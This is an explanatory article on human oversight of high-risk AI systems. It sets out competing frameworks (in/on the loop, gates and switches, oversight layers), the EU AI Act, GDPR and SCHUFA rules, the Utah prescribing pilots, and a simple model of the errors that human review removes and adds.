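# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems: its forms in design and operation, and how well it works

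## What counts as human oversight of an AI system

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Employers now use AI to rank job applicants, banks to score borrowers, hospitals to read scans, police forces to match faces, and welfare offices to pick out claims that look fraudulent. These systems make mistakes, and some make more mistakes about one group of people than about another. Laws and ethical guidelines have tended to prescribe the same remedy, a person who checks the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. There is far less agreement on what that person has to do, or when, and writers on the subject use the same few phrases for very different arrangements.

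A *high-risk AI system* is one whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights; in EU law, it is one in a category listed in the AI Act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads head scans. A patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan, which produces a series of X-ray slices through the head. The tool analyses the slices, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding). A radiologist or emergency doctor must then quickly review the flags, look at the images and decide on treatment. A missed bleed can kill the patient, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

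Long before that patient arrives, other people have determined much of which errors the tool will make. Developers chose the task, collected old scans, paid specialists to label them, trained a model on the labels and tested it. The hospital then chose where in its routine to use the tool and how high a probability should raise an alarm. After that, the tool's accuracy may drift as scanners and patients change, until someone retrains it or takes it out of service. These stages, from design to retirement, make up the system's life cycle.

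The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the *provider* and the *deployer*. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses it under its own authority. Here the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the provider's period of operation runs from first deployment to decommissioning, and that within it each deployer goes through its own rounds of setting up, using and inspecting the system. A review that the hospital regards as after the fact therefore takes place, for the company, in the middle of the product's working life.

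### How a human check can fail

An *override* is a human decision that departs from the system's output, as when a radiologist reports a bleed after the tool finds none. Overrides help when people make them in the right cases, but people can also override correct outputs or accept wrong ones.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. An example is a radiologist who sees a haemorrhage probability of 3%, relaxes, and misses a faint bright line at the edge of the brain. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. After a week of false alarms over harmless calcium deposits, the same radiologist may start to dismiss every alarm, including the correct ones.

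*Rubber-stamping* is formal approval of outputs without real examination, and it can happen without any bias. A clerk who has ninety seconds per file and is judged by the number of files completed will rubber-stamp outputs even with a low opinion of the software. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the factors that undermine oversight. The remedy therefore depends on the cause. A warning not to trust the software would not help the clerk, and it could push the radiologist from trusting it too much to trusting it too little.

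Two rates describe how well an overseer performs. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. Suppose the tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist who catches 30 of the 50 has a hit rate of 60%. If she also rejects 19 of the 950 correct readings, her false-alarm rate is 2%, and the check has removed 30 errors and added 19. In ordinary work, nobody can calculate either rate because nobody yet knows which readings are wrong. A supervisor can therefore mix a *planted error*, a case known to be wrong, into the overseer's work to measure attention and help maintain it.

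### In the loop, on the loop, in command

People have long spoken of humans "in" and "on" the loop in the debate over autonomous weapons. The versions used in European policy date from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (April 2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group that the Commission appointed. The Commission restated the guidelines' three terms the same day in a communication, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The guidelines are not binding, but the terms have remained in use.

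*Human-in-the-loop* there means human intervention "in every decision cycle of the system", which the text describes as neither possible nor desirable in many cases. *Human-on-the-loop* means the capability to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation. *Human-in-command* means the capability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. The European Commission added that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

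The definitions are loose. The expert group's text defined human-in-the-loop as the "capability" for intervention in every decision cycle, but the Commission's restatement dropped that word. The two versions describe very different jobs, because someone who only needs to be able to intervene can stop paying attention without delaying any decisions.

The expert group put human involvement in the design cycle under "on the loop", but machine-learning researchers use the terms almost the other way round. According to *Human In The Loop*, a reference page from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, the person in the loop is typically an annotator or reviewer who helps train, evaluate or run a model. Someone who labels head scans for a training set is therefore "in the loop" to an engineer and, on the 2019 wording, "on the loop" to a European official, even though the labeller will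 never see a live patient's scan and cannot stop the system.

Later writers have added their own meanings. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the three terms to levels of risk and reserve "on the loop" for low-risk systems. Their example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial. Most other authors would call that person in the loop, because the researcher works case by case and has little to do with deciding whether to use the system. A hospital that promises "a human in the loop" therefore commits to very little unless it says which sense it means.

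### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux propose asking what would happen without the person instead of where the person stands. The person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, a position Baum and Laux call a gate. The person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but they can prevent, change or override it, which Baum and Laux call a switch.

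In 2000 the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a scale of automation that researchers still use. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, so the human acts as a gate. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead, so the human acts as a switch. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but the distinction between gate and switch matters when the human is inattentive. If the human goes to lunch, the work piles up at level 5, while every decision goes through at level 6. An inattentive human can still let an error pass at level 5, but only by approving it.

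The term "human-in-command" is best kept for authority over whether, when and for what purpose anyone uses the system, which is separate from this axis. A hospital board has this authority, but a duty radiologist usually does not.

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop oversight by when the person acts. *Synchronous* oversight takes place during operation, as when an operator watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and can stop one immediately. *Asynchronous* oversight comes afterwards, when someone reads the day's logs or audits a week of decisions, and any correction affects only future decisions. *Anticipatory* oversight comes in advance. A person sets limits on what the system may do, and nobody has to be watching when it acts.

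Review is synchronous if the reviewer can still stop the decision, however long the delay, and asynchronous otherwise. Suppose a benefits office holds its automated letters until Friday evening, then posts those that a reviewer has not pulled out. This review is slow but synchronous. If the office instead posts the letters daily and the reviewer reads copies on Friday, the review is asynchronous, and a claimant wrongly refused on Monday has already received the refusal.

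Anticipatory oversight could include all of engineering, since every design choice limits a system's later behaviour. Baum and Laux therefore set three conditions: the limits must apply to a live process, they must be aimed at a particular setting, and people must be able to revise them in light of what the system does. A hospital that raises the diagnostic tool's alarm threshold after a month of false alarms meets these conditions, but a developer who permanently fixed the model's architecture does not. By the same reasoning, labelling the original training scans is design work, and the labeller is neither a gate nor a switch for any patient's diagnosis.

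A doctor who must approve every output, and has never refused one, is still a gate on the causal test, because no output takes effect without the doctor's approval. A supervisor who may object, but whose decisions take effect if they stay silent, is a switch. Staying silent doesn't change the decision, but this supervision can still be worth having, because a supervisor who is really watching would have stopped a bad decision, and this readiness to step in is a large part of oversight.

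A person can be in the loop without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux define an *overseer* as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the AI's risks. A doctor who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it meets no part of this definition.

Baum and Laux also make a stronger claim, that oversight is *always* an on-the-loop role, meaning that an overseer, as overseer, is not a necessary link in the chain. This seems wrong in the head-scan case, where the radiologist who must sign the report is in the loop and is also the person most likely to catch the tool's mistake. They reply that one person can hold two roles. The radiologist is a necessary link when making the diagnosis, but acts as an overseer when criticising and correcting the tool from outside it. This distinction is partly a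 matter of definition, and a reader may reasonably prefer to say that someone who carefully performs a necessary step is also overseeing. Keeping the roles apart has a practical purpose, since people who run a process get used to it and may have an interest in its smooth running, which makes them poor judges of its faults. Where nobody else can do the job, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or building the system so that it displays disagreements between the operator's judgment and an independent benchmark.

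The overseer's position also does not determine where their judgment comes from. A judge who receives a reoffending score can still weigh the case file and the law separately, and could have reached the same view without the score. Baum and Laux call this *complementary* intelligence. They call it *hybrid* when the person could not have formed the judgment without the system, as with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. A less obvious case is an intensive-care doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for years and has learned to see danger in the patterns it flags. The doctor has full power to override the alerts, but their sense of when to do so now comes partly from the system they are checking, so the check is less independent than it was meant to be.

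### The test case of a self-driving car

Baum and Laux apply their distinction to a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route around traffic, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is a gate for lane changes and for the destination, which the car cannot set alone. For the route, the driver is a switch, because the car follows its own choice unless the driver intervenes. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to react, so in the moment the driver is neither. But if the driver can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within a range fixed by law, that is anticipatory oversight. Whether the driver is "in the loop" therefore depends on which decision is at issue.

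The distinction between a gate and a switch holds up fairly well here, with one weakness. The label depends on how one defines the process, as Baum and Laux accept. If the decision is "change lane now", the driver is a gate, as they say. But if the decision is "which lane to drive in", the car's default is to stay in its current lane, and the driver's confirmation changes that default. The driver is then a switch, even though the car is the same.

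Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe the same difficulty on a factory line where machines make a product and a person inspects it. Management could treat the line as an automated process with an outside inspector or as a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management but warn that it can affect how people then run the line. The head-scan tool has the same problem, because the hospital could say that "a radiologist reads every scan" whether the tool only aids diagnosis or also reorders the reading queue. As a diagnostic aid, it can do nothing until the radiologist reports. If it also reorders the queue, it acts on its own, and a bleed that it wrongly ranks as routine waits at the bottom of the list, though no doctor decided that it should.

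The causal test also does not measure how much the person can contribute. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) address this in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause and query an outside source, in this case a human. They count a query as real only if the answer can lead to at least two different outputs. An emergency stop does not count as one of these because it produces no output.

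In *trivial monitoring*, the system makes no real queries to the human. For example, route-planning software offers one route, which the driver accepts or rejects. In *endpoint action*, the system makes exactly one query, and the human's answer is the final output, as when the software offers a fast route and a fuel-saving one and the driver picks. In *involved interaction*, the system makes more than one query, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", answers questions about times and luggage, and may decide to take a train instead.

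This classification groups oversight arrangements differently from the other one. In Baum and Laux's classification, a doctor who must approve each output but can only say yes or no is a gate. In Chiodo and colleagues' classification, the same doctor does trivial monitoring, which they match to "on the loop". Both descriptions are informative, because the doctor can stop any harmful output but cannot replace it with a better one. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because they think a person with more chances to intervene can catch more problems before the process ends, but they also argue that it makes the course of a decision harder to predict and explain.

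### Oversight as an assigned job

It is easy to put someone in a position to affect what an AI system does, but they need time, training and authority to do anything useful from it. Gaube and colleagues build their account of human oversight around those needs. Their paper came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, and Baum and Laux are among its twenty authors. It defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. On this account, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

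The word "deliberate" in the definition excludes a common arrangement, in which a manager assumes that whoever uses the tool will notice its mistakes. Under this definition, somebody has to assign oversight to a named person and train them for it. Success can be judged by three standards. The least demanding is that the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A more demanding standard is *error detection*, in which the person spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. The most demanding is *synergy*, in which the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. Rules that call for "effective" oversight seldom specify which standard must be met.

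Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, the source of hit rates and false-alarm rates. The overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must also have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and some action must be available that would deal with the risk in time. A radiologist who spots a faulty reading but cannot edit the report has no such action available.

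They then split oversight into at least three layers, since no single person can do all of it:

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. The radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
- *Systemic oversight* deals with patterns across many cases. A developer or clinical safety officer notices that accuracy has drifted, and someone retrains or redesigns the system or changes the way staff use it.
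- *Compliance oversight* enforces law and contracts. A hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining.

The layers of oversight depend on each other. A radiologist who overrides four false alarms has protected four patients, but the tool will keep raising the same false alarms unless someone who can change it hears about them. In the paper's example, the news reaches a clinical lead, who suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. Radiologists, in turn, can't detect some faults from individual scans. If a tool misses 5% of bleeds in men and 9% in women, only someone with the aggregate figures can see the disparity, and that person may never look at a scan.

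### Oversight or control

Manheim and Homewood define oversight more narrowly. They reviewed the literature on AI and on management, and found writers using "oversight", "monitoring" and "control" interchangeably. They propose reserving *control* for operational measures taken before or during operation to prevent failures. *Oversight* would then mean what people do after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair the damage and give someone a reason to prevent future failures. They call the two together *supervision*.

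On this usage, a limit programmed into a fuel-injection pump is control, because the pump works too fast for any person to step in. An appeal to a human against an automated refusal is oversight, and so is accident reporting. Testers who attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses are also doing oversight, but their work protects nobody until someone fixes what they find. The paper adds that oversight meant to prevent failures needs some control to act through.

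Gaube and colleagues treat a radiologist who corrects a report before it reaches the ward as a standard case of real-time oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood would call it control. Most laws and most researchers use "oversight" for both, and that usage is too established to change. The distinction is still useful for assessing any proposed safeguard, because it separates safeguards that stop an error from those that find it later. Manheim and Homewood also argue that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined computer decision gives the process "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that a human in the loop can exercise real control, provided the designers intended it and can argue that the arrangement achieves it.

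### The Utah acne pilot

A pilot scheme in Utah uses several of these arrangements in turn. Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatment, announced on 5 October 2026 that it had authorisation for the scheme (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026). The AI issues new prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but it can choose only from a short list of skin treatments (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

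| Arrangement | In the terms of Baum and Laux | Layer, after Gaube and colleagues | In the terms of Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of permitted treatments | On the loop, anticipatory, if people can revise the list | Systemic | Control |
| Patients 1 to 100: approval of each prescription | In the loop (gate) | Real-time | Control |
| Patients 101 to 500: review afterwards | On the loop, asynchronous | Between real-time and systemic | Oversight |
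| After patient 500: weekly sample | On the loop, asynchronous | Systemic | Oversight |

The opening stage is a gate regardless of how physicians use it. Whether it is also oversight depends on details that can't be inferred from the word "approves": how long a physician spends on each case, what information is on the screen, whether refusing has negative consequences for the physician, and whether the physician can prescribe something different or only refuse. Chiodo and colleagues use this last distinction to separate trivial monitoring from endpoint action.

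The large change comes at patient 101, when the AI's decision takes effect by default. Patients 101 to 500 are hard to assign to a layer because a decision can take effect well before it causes harm. Baum and Laux draw the boundary when the decision takes effect, and Gaube and colleagues draw it when harm occurs. A patient applies an acne cream for weeks, so a physician who finds a bad choice the next morning is too late to stop the prescription but may well be in time to prevent a rash. With the head-scan tool, a review that late would be useless, so whether reviewing decisions afterwards is a fair safeguard depends on the setting.

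With the weekly sample, a physician will probably never see most patients' prescriptions, but the sample can reveal a recurring fault. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a physician reads 50 a week. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong prescription is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If the physician notices 70% of the wrong prescriptions they read, the chance of noticing at least one is about 30% in one week and about 94% over eight weeks. That is a respectable test of the system, but it does not help the patients whose wrong prescriptions fell outside the sample.

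People outside the consulting room decide whether the scheme runs at all, which is the human-in-command part of oversight. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), signed by that Utah office and others including the state's licensing division, gives the company relief from certain rules for twelve months. Under the agreement, other federal, state and local law still applies, and the relief is not an endorsement of the company's use of AI. Nolla's scheme is one of several. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that Utah had just approved three new pilots that could eventually supply care plans and medication without human review.

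An earlier Utah scheme, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, also reduces physician review in stages. Physicians review the output for the first 250 patients "in real time" and for the next 1,000 retrospectively, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. "In real time" could mean that each renewal waits for a physician's approval, but it could equally mean that a physician watches renewals go through and can stop one. If the physician is busy, a mistaken renewal would be held under the first arrangement but could reach the patient under the second.

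## What the law asks of designers and operators

Utah set the terms of Nolla's pilot in an agreement with that one company. The European Union's AI Act instead sets general duties for all high-risk systems, from hiring software to the head-scan tool. Article 14 places duties on the provider and Article 26 on the deployer.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated in July 2026, begins by requiring providers to build high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. It is especially meant to address risks that remain after the provider has met the AI Act's other requirements,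 such as risk management and record-keeping.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The maker of the head-scan tool might design the screen to show the probability only after the radiologist has looked at the images. It might also tell hospitals to have a second doctor read scans from patients on blood thinners. The provider chooses the measure in both cases, though it may never have seen the ward. The paragraph does not prevent a provider from relying mostly on instructions to the deployer.

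The provider must also supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
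- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

An inspector can test the stop button by pressing it, but understanding and awareness are states of mind and much harder to inspect. The list also does not specify the form of oversight, since a radiologist who must sign every report (a gate) and a supervisor who may object (a switch) could both have all five abilities. Nor does it specify how many errors the overseer should catch.

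Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt, but only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's value. The word "separately" suggests that the second person should do more than countersign, but the article does not specify whether they may see the first person's answer.

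### The deployer's duty to staff the check

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from VDE, the German electrical engineering association.

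So the provider must make a good check possible, and the deployer must find someone able to do it. Neither article limits how many cases that person handles in an hour. A clerk with ninety seconds per file may still be trained and fully authorised. The courts may have to decide whether "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies, because an amending regulation adopted that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026),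 systems in service before these dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore keep using it without ever having to comply with Article 14.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are missing. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so in practice the standard will determine much of what "effective" oversight means. The European Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

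The standard EN 18229-1 was originally meant to cover human oversight, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. The drafters have since split it. Part 1 now covers only logging, and oversight has moved to Part 3, which the German standards institute, DIN, published as a draft in August 2026, with comments open until 7 October (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). DIN's contents list for Part 3 is more practical than the Act, with clauses on how quickly a person must react, what to do where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and limits to the risk that providers may leave for deployers to manage.

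Official guidance adds little so far. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and they are not binding. Guidelines on meeting the requirements are to follow, and work on them was planned for 2026, according to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website.

Under the draft, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because a person in the process does not change what the system is for. An employer therefore cannot avoid the Act by having a recruiter confirm the software's choices. Laux and Ruschemeier nevertheless find a gap in Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human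 review". The provider judges before launch whether its system meets this condition, and the Act sets no standard for proper review. If reviewers simply go along with the system, it influences decisions without proper review, yet the safeguards in Article 14 do not apply.

### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Because the right covers only fully automated decisions, an organisation may avoid the article entirely by adding a person to the process. This gives it a strong incentive to add someone even if that person does very little.

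Data-protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines, quoted in the Spanish authority's guidance (AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*), that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, oversight has to be meaningful, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The AEPD adds its own tests, including whether reviewers face penalties for disagreeing and whether they have enough time. For example, a reviewer assigned 100 hundred-page reports a day would need to read 21 pages a minute.

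The Court of Justice of the EU went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely a person is to repay and passes the score to lenders, who decide on the loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively in making its own decision. On a narrower reading, Article 22 would not cover this arrangement, because an employee of the lender, not SCHUFA, decides on the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as applying even where that employee has real power to decide otherwise.

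They conclude that a deployer could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A bank might train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias and let them override any score. But if the officers still reject practically everyone below a certain score, the score determines the outcome. Proof is difficult because outsiders can hardly ever establish that a person really made a given decision.

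In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, advises deployers to presume that a system is acting autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to add effective oversight. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of undue deference, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right.

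California's privacy agency finalised regulations on automated decision-making in September 2025 that include a binding definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. This is close to the European guidelines of 2018, but it differs from the SCHUFA ruling, which is based on how much the score determined the outcome. A loan officer who studies every file and always follows the score would seem to meet California's definition, but the decision might still count as automated in the EU.

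### What an organisation would have to show

The European Data Protection Supervisor's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns these general terms into things an organisation can count. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and expressly not a test of legal compliance, so failing it does not necessarily mean an institution has broken the law.

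Some items are administrative, including defined roles, an escalation procedure, and training that covers known failures. Others concern working conditions. Operators should have a maximum workload per shift, have no other tasks while overseeing the system, and be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. For high-stakes decisions, more than one person should review each case independently, with a documented way to break ties.

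The most demanding items concern measurement. The institution should set indicators such as the error detection rate and how often operators override the system. It should log and analyse every override, and audit a sample of decisions, for example 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. It should periodically have operators decide without the system's help. It should also plant errors and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. An override count is hard to interpret by itself, because few overrides could mean either an excellent system or an inattentive operator. Planted errors help to distinguish between the two.

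Under the checklist, oversight is also the wrong remedy for a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm. The EDPS regards the design of such a system as deficient, and the institution should deal with the risks before putting the system into production.

### Do these rules assume too much of people?

Ben Green raised the best-known objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviewed 41 such policies. He argued that the evidence shows people cannot do what the policies expect of them. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept bad advice and override good advice. In his view, the policies also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty or controversial system look acceptable. An agency then adopts it, and when it goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can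 blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The second half of this argument applies less to the AI Act than the first. Human oversight is one of several requirements in the Act, and a provider cannot lawfully skip the others because a person will be watching the system. But the Act does not require anyone to show, before a system goes into use, that its overseers catch errors at an acceptable rate, which is the evidence Green wants. Green also designed his remedy for public agencies. The demand for evidence could fairly easily extend to hospitals, but a public vote on each hospital's system for reading scans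 seems impractical.

Johann Laux's reply, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), accepts that overseers are unreliable but would still use them. Democracies place checks on officials because they do not assume that officials will be competent and honest, and Laux would design human oversight in the same way. Both Green and Laux put the burden on the institution, but they differ on what to do when there is little evidence that the human check works. Green would hold the system back, while Laux would add safeguards around the people. Which is better depends partly on whether agencies would adopt fewer bad systems if they could not promise a human check, and that is hard to know.

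Laux and Ruschemeier make a narrower criticism of Article 14's wording on automation bias. The article requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but does not require anyone to reduce it. Research links the bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls most of the other factors, but its duties in Article 26 do not mention the bias. A provider could therefore treat a paragraph about automation bias in the manual as sufficient, while a hospital using the system increases the workload by doubling the number of scans per shift.

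Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a better reading of the existing text. Because Article 14 says oversight must be *effective*, they think a warning that changes nothing should not count as compliance, and deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. Their interpretation is persuasive but would be awkward to enforce. One bad decision does not prove bias, which shows up only across many decisions. Experts would probably have to infer it from working conditions or from time stamps showing how long each review took.

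It may also be unclear which decisions were bad. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a hiring system's provider treats the output as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), so the system fails the provider's test by less than one candidate. An overseer who accepts the list might be deferring to the system or using good judgment, and EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

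Rules that target only automation bias may also tempt providers to design systems that make overseers doubt every output. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on algorithm aversion. They thought that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be ideal, but doubted that lawmakers or standards bodies would want to impose the expense. The 2026 amendments left the "remain aware" wording in place, but the draft of EN 18229-3 has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it.

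## When a human check should reduce errors: the theory

The AI Act leaves open what has to be true of the overseer, the system and the job for a human check to reduce errors. Researchers from several fields have answered this question, partly with definitions and partly with mathematics. The mathematics implies that a check that helps with a poor system can make results worse when the system is good.

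### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions. The overseer must have *causal power*, which means they can take some action that would avert the harm. They must also have *epistemic access*, which means they know enough about the situation to see the risk and choose that action. They need *self-control* to decide on the action and carry it out. Finally, they must have *fitting intentions*, which means they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

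An overseer who lacks causal power can watch the system but can't intervene. The stop button may be broken, or the organisation may routinely ignore objections. Sterz and colleagues call such options "pseudo-options". An unattractive action, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as a real option, though an overseer may be very reluctant to take it.

A person can have epistemic access without perfect knowledge. A radiologist must be able to tell when a probability from the head-scan tool is implausible, but needn't know how the tool computed it. Seeing the output can make its errors harder to spot. A judge who sees a high reoffending score before reading the file will tend to notice the evidence that fits the score.

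Self-control can fail in conscientious people. If watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails even though the person has a working stop button and knows when to press it.

An overseer may have bad intentions, as when a racist overseer of a university admissions system overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. Conflicting intentions are probably more common. A hiring manager who also has to watch for unfairness may find that the only way to correct it is to interview people who look less suitable, when their job is to find the most suitable. Accountability can also backfire, since an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let through errors they have noticed.

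On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A clerk who has ninety seconds per file can't know enough to judge it, and so is not fully responsible for the errors that get through. This supports Ben Green's complaint that human oversight lets vendors and agencies blame the wrong person.

The conditions can help explain why an arrangement failed, but they can't predict how well one will work. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms like "sufficient" knowledge vague because different jobs need different amounts. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A hospital could decide that its radiologists meet all four conditions and still not know whether their reviews remove more errors than they add.

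### Errors removed and errors added

That question needs numbers. Let p be the system's error rate, h the overseer's hit rate and f their false-alarm rate. Assume that the overseer puts right every error they catch, and that every false alarm turns a right output into a wrong one. The error rate after review is then

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the errors the overseer misses, and the second is the errors they introduce. For example, an overseer might catch half of the wrong outputs (h = 0.5) and wrongly reject 3% of the right ones (f = 0.03). If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the overseer misses errors in 10% of cases and introduces them in 2.4%, so review cuts the error rate from 20% to 12.4%.

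If the vendor improves the system so that it is wrong only 5% of the time, and the overseer works exactly as before, they miss errors in 2.5% of cases and add errors in 2.85%. The total is 5.35%, so the hospital would have had fewer errors without the review. The break-even point is p = f/(h + f), which is about 5.7% here. Below that error rate, correct outputs are so common that even a low false-alarm rate adds more errors than the review catches.

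However, the overseer may not keep working as before. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two influences on the hit rate: *sensitivity*, which is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and *response bias*, which is how much evidence they need before they call an output wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to study overseers, since an intervention may affect one and not the other. A clearer display of the scan might improve sensitivity, while a warning not to trust the software might only make the radiologist more willing to reject its outputs, which raises both hits and false alarms.

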